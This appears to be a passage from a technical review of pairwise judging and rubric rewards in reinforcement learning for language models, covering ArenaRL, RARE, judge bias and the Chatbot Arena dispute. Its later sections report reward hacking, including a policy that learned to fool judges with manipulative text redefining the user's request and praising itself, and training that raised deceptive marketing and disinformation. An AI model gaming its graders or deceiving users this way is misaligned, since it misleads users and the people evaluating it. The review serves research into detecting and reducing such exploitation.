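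Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The repair starts with the clearest result and places A above B. It then places B above C, which implies that A is above C, so it discards C's narrow win over A. A, B and C now have 2, 1 and 0 wins, instead of 1 each.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts show how far apart the rollouts are in quality. But once the repair has removed a group's cycles and ties, the win counts always run from $G-1$ down to 0 in steps of one, so they show only how the rollouts rank. A cycle among three rollouts often suggests that they are about equally good, and the repair replaces it with a strict order.

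The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained with several rewards and reasoned before answering. All the judges in the table have 8 billion parameters and learned from the same 40,500 human preferences.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Score from a conventional reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
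| Probability of beating the greedy answer | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins, with eight votes and repair | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |

Counting wins gave better results than the conventional reward model on all five benchmarks, including WildBench, where Shen and colleagues found hardly any benefit. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, it mainly avoided a drop in score that the other two rewards caused. Even with a 3-billion-parameter judge, counting wins gave better results on every benchmark than the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

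Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between the third and fourth rows as evidence for ranking over scoring. But the third row's reward also comes from a comparison, with the policy's greedy answer as the anchor. Unlike win counting, it needs one comparison per rollout rather than 28 per group, and it uses the probability the judge assigns to its verdict, which tends towards certainty once the judge has reasoned in writing. Either difference could explain the gap.

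The extra votes increased the number of judge calls per group from 28 to 224 and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.3 points. When the policy answered without reasoning, they raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.2 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 0.6. The benefit was small for eight times as many judge calls, perhaps because comparing each rollout with seven opponents already averages out much of the noise in its result.

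### Criteria written for each pair

A fixed rubric may miss what distinguishes two answers. *Open Rubric System* (Jia et al.) has the judge write new criteria for every pair. The judge lists the main differences between the answers, then writes weighted criteria that address them, following a general guideline on what to prioritise. It compares the answers on each criterion using a scale from −2 to +2, and a program computes the weighted average.

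For example, two travel plans might differ mainly in that one uses a night train. The judge could write a criterion on cost with a weight of 3 and one on sightseeing time with a weight of 2. If the night-train plan is slightly better on cost (+1) and much worse on sightseeing (−2), its score is $(3\times1-2\times2)/5=-0.2$, a narrow loss. The judge repeats the process with the plans in the opposite order, and if the verdict changes, the result is "same".

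On four benchmarks of judging ability, an off-the-shelf model with 235 billion parameters averaged 89.4 per cent with this method. It averaged 86.1 per cent when it scored answers separately under the same principles, and 87.5 per cent when it compared them without first listing the differences. On one benchmark, RewardBench v2, replacing the refined guideline with the original draft lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 85.4 per cent, a slightly larger drop than switching to separate scores caused.

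Jia and colleagues then trained an in-house policy, also with 235 billion parameters, using each of three rewards. As in *Writing-Zero*, each rollout was compared with one anchor from its group. The average over five benchmarks was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with pointwise scores against rubrics and 71.3 with pairwise rubrics. About half of the gain from pointwise to pairwise came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing, where the score rose from 49.4 to 54.4. The other benchmarks test instruction following, emotional understanding and factual knowledge, so none of the five directly measures the quality of the policy's own writing.

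The training log also provides rare evidence of how well a pairwise judge can distinguish similar rollouts. The judge returned "same" for about 30 per cent of pairs at the start of training, rising to 45 per cent by step 70 and staying there. On the benchmarks, the figure was between 6 and 20 per cent. Even a strong judge that writes criteria for each pair fails to give a consistent verdict on nearly half of the comparisons later in training. Pairwise comparison delays the loss of contrast seen with scores, but doesn't prevent it. However, because this judge marks uncertain pairs as "same", training can leave them out.

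Judging took 45 per cent of the time in each training step, more than any other part, and used 128 graphics processors. Generating the rollouts took 33 per cent. The whole run of 149 steps lasted about five days.

### ArenaRL on writing tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested ArenaRL on writing. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 10,000 examples from a writing dataset, then used another 10,000 for reinforcement learning. The overall score, an average of ten results from three benchmarks, was 72.2 after fine-tuning, 73.6 with GRPO, 73.0 with GSPO and 80.3 with ArenaRL.

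These benchmarks score each answer separately, so the lead can't come from a match between pairwise training and pairwise testing. On the six parts of WritingBench, ArenaRL averaged 77.5 and GRPO 70.2, a lead of 7.3 points. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, RRC-SCR led GRPO by only 1.0 point on the same benchmark. The two teams used different starting models and training data. In ArenaRL's test, GRPO barely improved on the fine-tuned model, and it had failed to improve on it in travel planning, so a weak baseline may explain part of the larger gap. On HelloBench's question-answering tasks, which depend mostly on what the model already knows, ArenaRL and GRPO tied at 79.1.

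### What developers have disclosed

Developers seldom publish details of how they train their largest models. One of the clearer disclosures concerns Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Moonshot says the model acts as its own critic on tasks such as writing a research report. According to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, the developers first fine-tuned the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The policy then answers a wide range of general prompts, and the critic ranks the answers by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, including some annotated by people.

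A fixed critic may fall behind as the policy improves. Moonshot therefore keeps training the critic on rollouts with checkable rewards, hoping that better judgement on mathematics or code carries over to tasks without a checkable answer. The disclosure shows that Moonshot found pairwise ranking practical for a very large model, but it does not report the gain over pointwise scoring.

*Open Rubric System* is similar in scale and comes from the Alibaba team that builds applications with Qwen models. But Jia and colleagues describe their work as a controlled test with one policy and leave validation in production to future work. Amap's trial of ArenaRL used real business data, but the metric was undefined. Production use is therefore stronger evidence that pairwise training is feasible than that it is better.

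### Scores against criteria that change

Pointwise scores can also stop separating rollouts because every rollout satisfies the same criteria. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, treat this as a fault in the rubric and replace the criteria that no longer discriminate. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts, and the judge scores each one separately on three to eight criteria.
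2. The method looks for criteria on which all eight rollouts received full marks.
3. A second language model reads the eight rollouts together and replaces up to three of these criteria with new ones, based on differences that the remaining criteria miss.
4. The judge scores the same rollouts on the new criteria, and GRPO uses the revised totals.
5. The new criteria stay in place for the next time the policy receives that request.

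In one example, eight scripts for a ghost story all included the elements the user had asked for. The new criterion was whether the events had a coherent explanation. One script kept full marks because its ending explained the earlier clues. Another received zero because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Tian and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts, and GPT-5.4 scored the scripts on twelve fixed measures. The model scored 63.7 out of 100 before training, 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics and 75.8 after training with changing ones. These figures are averages over four training runs, so the 3.8-point gain from changing the rubrics is more reliable than most differences between methods in this field. The gain was largest when the new criteria described flaws to avoid. Criteria that described desirable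 qualities gave a score of 74.0, and a mixture gave 74.6.

Tian and colleagues adapted two earlier methods that, like RARE, revise criteria during training, and both did slightly worse than fixed rubrics. One difference is that RARE doesn't change a criterion until all the rollouts satisfy it, so it keeps criteria that still distinguish between them.

People also preferred the scripts from the new method. Five computer science doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts blind, with three of them judging each pair. The majority preferred the model trained with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained with fixed rubrics in 13. The other nine were ties or had no majority. Counting each of these as half a win gives the model trained with changing rubrics a win rate of 70.8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60.0 to 80.8. The students weren't professional screenwriters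 and all the scripts came from one training run, but this is clearer human support than Writing-R1 received against the reward-trained model it was compared with.

The gains on other kinds of writing were smaller. On WritingBench, the score out of 10 was 8.22 before training, 8.26 with fixed rubrics and 8.34 with changing ones. On BiGGen Bench, a test of general requests scored from 1 to 5, the corresponding scores were 4.04, 4.15 and 4.26. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

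The new criteria gave the eight rollouts different scores 78 per cent of the time. A noisy judge could also produce different scores, but the improvement on the fixed measures and in the human comparison suggests that much of the difference reflected quality. The effect fades as the policy learns, and when Tian and colleagues sampled new scripts at the end of training, the replacement criteria separated them in 43 per cent of cases.

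Replacing criteria added only 7.8 per cent to the number of model calls, so RARE keeps most of the efficiency advantage of pointwise scoring. It still requires some comparison, because the model that writes the new criteria has to compare the rollouts to find out how they differ, much as the judge does in *Open Rubric System*. RARE makes that comparison once per group and then scores each rollout separately.

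Tian and colleagues didn't compare their model with one trained on pairwise verdicts. The nearest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who tested three methods that score rollouts separately and adjust the weights of the criteria during training. The best of these averaged 57.4, compared with 61.8 for RRC-SCR. But these methods can only reweight existing criteria, which doesn't help when every rollout satisfies all of them. A direct test would train the same policy with RARE and with a round robin, using the same judge and number of judge tokens, and have people compare the results.

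## Judge bias and the missing absolute standard

Training on comparisons makes a policy better at winning, and the fifth premise is that it also improves the answers. But a policy can win more often without improving if its judge favours long answers, a confident tone, tidy formatting or agreement with the user. Researchers call this reward hacking. Lambert distinguishes this over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised model earns more reward on new prompts, but that reward no longer tracks what users want. Testing on new prompts with the same judge therefore won't reveal the problem.

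### How a judge's taste enters the policy

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The bias includes a liking for wordiness, for flattery and for answers that vouch for their own quality. In a comparison, any bonus that both answers receive cancels out. If answer $y$ has quality $q(y)$ and receives a style bonus $b(y)$, the verdict on $y_1$ and $y_2$ depends on

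$$\big[q(y_1)-q(y_2)\big]+\big[b(y_1)-b(y_2)\big]+\text{noise}.$$

Suppose that the answers are close in strength and that each update multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{\eta w}$, where $w$ is its win rate and $\eta$ a small step size. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the averages over the policy's answers then change by about

$$\Delta\bar q\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\big[\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)\big],\qquad \Delta\bar b\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\big[\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Cov}(q,b)\big].$$

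Quality and the style bonus grow at different rates, and the one that varies more among the rollouts grows faster. Early in training, quality might have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the style bonus one of 0.2. If the two are uncorrelated, 90 per cent of the improvement measured by the judge is improvement in quality. Once the standard deviation of quality has shrunk to 0.1, only 20 per cent is. If style also comes at the expense of quality, for example because a confident tone replaces useful warnings, quality can fall while the policy keeps winning. With standard deviations of 0.1 for quality and 0.2 for style, this happens when the correlation between them is below −0.5.

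The group size $G$ appears in neither formula, so a larger group doesn't cure the bias.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* warns that comparisons may even make the bias worse. In one example, from Tripathi and colleagues, rewritten answers won far more often in comparisons than under separate scores. But Writing-Zero's pairwise training produced shorter answers with less self-praise than training with a conventional reward model did. How easy a judge is to exploit therefore seems to depend on more than whether it compares answers or scores them separately.

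### Experiments with an outside grader

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* provides the most direct test. The researchers trained two smaller pairwise judges to reproduce the preferences of a large "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b. One named a winner immediately and agreed with the gold judge on 90.0 per cent of test pairs. The other reasoned first and agreed on 94.8 per cent. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with win rates within the group as rewards. To track progress, both the training judge and the gold judge compared the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent, GPT-4o.

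The policy trained with the first judge showed severe reward hacking, scoring well with that judge but not with the gold judge. A judge that is right on nine out of ten ordinary pairs can still be a poor guide for training, because training pushes the policy towards the cases the judge gets wrong.

The second policy also scored very well with the gold judge. On Arena-Hard-V2 it scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's much stronger o3 (92.4 and 86.8). But its answers were manipulative, with text meant to redefine the user's request and repeated claims about their own quality. GPT-4.1, which graded the benchmark and had no part in the training, often treated the invented requirements as the user's own. The scores from both outside graders therefore showed an improvement that users would not have noticed.

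Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked two training runs on separate benchmarks. Their reward models had learned from pairwise preferences but scored one answer at a time. In one run the policy replied to patients in counselling conversations, and in the other it wrote short stories. In both, the reward kept rising over 200 steps while the benchmark score rose and then fell. The table also shows their remedy, a growing list of penalties for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage.

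| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large language model, read 32 recent rollouts and could propose a penalty for a new habit. A smaller judge then checked every rollout for the listed habits. GLM 5.2 also graded the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured answers that avoided the habits it had named. When another model, Kimi K3, regraded the answers, the final scores were 4.06 with penalties and 3.54 without, so the gain doesn't depend on GLM 5.2's grading.

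Training models to win can encourage deception as well as wordiness. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, despite instructions to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the figures don't show how often such tactics would work on people.

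### When the training judge grades the test

Several of the main results for pairwise training come from tests in which the training judge was also a grader:

| Method and test | Training judge | Graders |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament-GRPO, main results | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| Tournament-GRPO, regrading after the first epoch | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B |
| MatrixReward, all four benchmarks | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.6-35B |
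| ArenaRL, its own benchmarks | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| ArenaRL, Deep Research Bench | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

A shared judge doesn't make an improvement false, but it means that the test can't distinguish better answers from answers that suit this judge.

The regrading of Tournament-GRPO shows how much the choice of judge can affect results. In Yang and colleagues' main results, GRPO with a separate score for each criterion was the best of the five pointwise methods, at 42.8, but under the second judge it scored 24.2 and came last of the five. The four regraded tournament models still beat all the pointwise methods, so their lead doesn't come only from fitting one judge's preferences. However, both judges and the policy are Qwen models and may share some preferences.

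MatrixReward's results are more exposed to judge bias because one model graded everything. Shen and colleagues told this judge that length and formatting are not evidence of quality, and they acknowledge that a policy may inherit its judge's biases. Grading by a second model would help to explain the large lead of pairwise methods on AlpacaEval 2.

A bias peculiar to the shared judge, Qwen3-Max, is unlikely to explain all of ArenaRL's lead over GRPO on travel planning. Zhang and colleagues report a lead of 25.4 points, averaged over two graders, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. If Claude Sonnet 4's scores had shown no lead, Qwen3-Max's would have had to show one of about 51 points, which would be an extreme bias. This calculation does not rule out a bias that both graders share. ArenaRL also led when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader, but by less.

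*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a related study of how to select answer pairs for training, notes that results can change with the judge that labels the data or grades the outcome, so it reports scores on a general test of ability alongside the win rates.

### What independent graders and people add

An independent grader is most useful during training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same answers every 20 steps. If one judge simply scores higher by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to fit its answers to the training judge.

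This check would have caught the first policy in the gold-judge experiment but probably not the second, because manipulative answers raised both judges' ratings. A panel of judges is harder to fool. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as graders and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Measured against human graders in medicine and science, the individual models had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, which is about how well human graders agree with each other. But the three models may make the same mistakes, especially on answers that a policy has optimised to deceive language models.

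People can often spot such answers by reading a few of them. In the gold-judge experiment, the researchers found the manipulation by reading the outputs. A related policy trained on pointwise scores used the same trick in more than 100 examples they checked. Reading a small sample at every checkpoint takes little time compared with a training run.

Modest improvements take more comparisons to detect. If people prefer the new policy 55 per cent of the time, a test needs about 780 comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they prefer it 60 per cent of the time, the test needs about 190. The human comparison between Writing-R1 and the reward-trained model had only 46 decisive results. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, even the larger test might cost less than a thousand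 dollars if the raters need no special expertise.

### Why winning doesn't measure progress

A policy always wins half its matches against itself, so its average win rate stays the same whether all its travel plans improve or all lose their warning about the last train home. Yang and colleagues' three-tournament model lost 4.5 benchmark points in its second epoch, but the points awarded in each tournament still totalled seven.

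Comparing successive versions only partly shows whether a model is improving. Suppose each new version beats the previous one 60 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, after ten such steps the last version would beat the first 98 per cent of the time. If preferences are circular, though, the last version might lose to the first. And if each win came from a slightly more confident tone, the judge would prefer the last version even though it was no better.

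Developers can save a set of answers before training and compare every checkpoint with them. This takes fairly few judge calls. Comparing answers to 300 prompts in both orders takes 600 calls, while a single training step with 16 prompts and groups of eight takes 448 if the judge compares every pair once. Including reference answers of different strengths keeps the test informative as the policy improves.

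A fixed reference keeps the standard from moving, but it doesn't correct the judge's bias. The manipulative policy also did well against GPT-4o's fixed answers. The check therefore needs an independent grader, or a program for abilities that can be tested automatically, such as arithmetic or following formatting instructions. Automatic tests can reveal declines in ability that the comparisons miss, but they can't establish that a travel plan is good.

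### What happened in a public arena

Chatbot Arena illustrates a risk of optimising models for pairwise human judgements. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into a ranking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (March 2025) warned that models might overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

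A month later, Meta advertised a score that put its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, whose answers tended to be long and full of emoji. When the site's operator, LMArena, tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. People had cast the votes, so using human judges doesn't by itself prevent a developer from optimising for style.

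*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that some companies could test several private variants and publish only the best result. It named Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, and found that one provider had tested 27 variants. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64 per cent of matches instead of half. The ranking formula assumes that nobody selects results this way.

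The researchers had a stake in the matter. The software developer Simon Willison quotes them explaining that they first noticed the irregularities when their own open-weight model seemed to appear in fewer matches than closed models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies submitted more because they developed more. It said it had helped Cohere, a smaller company, test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also pointed out that scores the critics had cited as different, such as 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error.

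Equal access would make selection fairer between companies, but the published scores would still be too high. The margins of error, about 20 to 27 points, suggest that chance plays a limited part. If these are 95 per cent margins, picking the best of ten equally good variants would add only about 16 to 21 points. An increase of 100 points requires variants that voters like to different degrees. A company that keeps the most popular variant is then doing slowly, with human voters, what pairwise training does with a language model as judge. The improvement in popularity may be real, but the votes don't show whether voters prefer the variant because it is more accurate or because it is more charming.

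Arena (formerly LMArena) limits its leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public, under a policy last updated in April 2026. This rule would exclude a special version like Maverick's, but it doesn't prevent a company from testing many variants and releasing the one that voters like best. Arena has also kept a public log of changes to its methods since July 2025. Its ranking code and part of its data were already public under an earlier version of the rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*.

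### Sameness and differences in taste

Some faults don't show up in a single comparison. By the end of Baldo and colleagues' run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In the counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. One such reply is harmless, and a judge that compares answers to only one prompt can't detect that many other replies open the same way. Such habits even spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the story prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

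Letting the judge see more of the conversation didn't solve the problem. In another run, the policy wrote up to four replies in a row to a simulated patient, so the reward model could see the earlier ones, but the reward still rose while the benchmark score fell. The penalties worked better, partly because the model that proposed them saw rollouts from 16 different prompts at once. The "Okay" habit spread until a penalty targeted it. A diversity bonus within each group, like the one Cao and colleagues use, can't detect repetition across prompts.

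A policy may also lose variety because its judge represents only one taste. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, studied how much creative professionals agree. They asked 28 designers, video editors and other specialists from 13 countries to assess AI-generated images, videos and web designs. They collected roughly 15,000 judgements, including 5,940 pairwise choices, 5,940 ratings and written reasons.

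The professionals agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on how attractive it was. They largely agreed about failures such as illegible text, but their rankings of competent work depended more on personal taste. One reviewer thought an advertising image looked like luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that models should meet the shared standards reliably and let users steer the rest. Their study didn't cover prose, but Shah and colleagues saw similar disagreement when people compared advertising slogans.

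Differences in taste limit even a perfectly accurate judge. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers prefer a packed itinerary and 40 per cent a relaxed one. A judge that always reports the majority's choice teaches the policy to write only packed itineraries. Reporting the 60 to 40 split doesn't help, because without a KL penalty the Nash policy still always gives the majority's choice. A developer can avoid this by including the traveller's taste in the prompt and having the judge apply it. For requests that leave taste unspecified, win rates should also be reported by rater group, since an average can hide a dissatisfied minority.

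### Repairing the judge

A rubric can direct the judge's attention away from style, but it isn't enough to stop policies from exploiting the judge. In further runs of the gold-judge experiment with pointwise scores, a 14-billion-parameter judge used rubrics written by the gold judge. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still learned to exploit it. A larger judge only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

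Checks on specific requirements seem to help more. *RLMR* (2025) combined a reward model for writing quality with a check that the text met the user's constraints. In a human evaluation of 200 samples, the model trained on writing quality alone did worse on both instruction following and content. With the checks, the policy can lose reward for sacrificing substance for style, but the checks cover only stated requirements.

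Length control corrects for length bias after judging, usually by estimating how much length affects the verdicts and then calculating the win rate for answers of equal length. Arena-Hard's version also adjusts for formatting. The manipulative policy won more than 95 per cent of its comparisons without this correction and still scored 90.8 and 86.2 with it. Such corrections remove only the effects of the features they measure, and applying them to test results doesn't change what the policy learned in training.

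Baldo and colleagues retrained the judge on its mistakes by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred answer avoided all the habits on their list and the rejected one showed at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6 and 78.5 per cent), but a policy trained with it exploited it again, mostly through different habits. Penalties written during training can target new habits, but only after the policy has begun to use them.

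Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, instead tried to teach judges why people prefer an answer. A judge trained only on correct verdicts gets no direct guidance on which criteria to apply. Their method uses preferences that come with a short written reason:

1. The judge compares two answers and writes out its reasoning.
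2. A copy of the same model also receives the human's reason and predicts each next word of that reasoning.
3. Training moves the judge's predictions towards the copy's.
4. The method skips the 70 per cent of positions where the human's reason most increases the copy's certainty. This is meant to teach the judge a range of relevant criteria instead of one set phrase.

This judge, with 30 billion parameters, chose the better answer in 80.5 per cent of chat comparisons, compared with 74.1 per cent for a judge trained only on verdicts. On factual accuracy, the figures were 79.2 and 71.8 per cent. This judge did slightly worse on one of two mathematics tests.

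Hong and colleagues also had each judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5, which had no part in training the judges, then compared the winners with reference answers. The winners' success rate was 63.2 per cent with the new judge and 55.6 per cent with the one trained only on verdicts. This is promising, but the model that wrote the eight texts wasn't learning from the judge. In reinforcement learning, the policy can find the judge's weaknesses over hundreds of updates, and the gold-judge experiment showed that training with a more accurate judge can still produce a deceptive policy.
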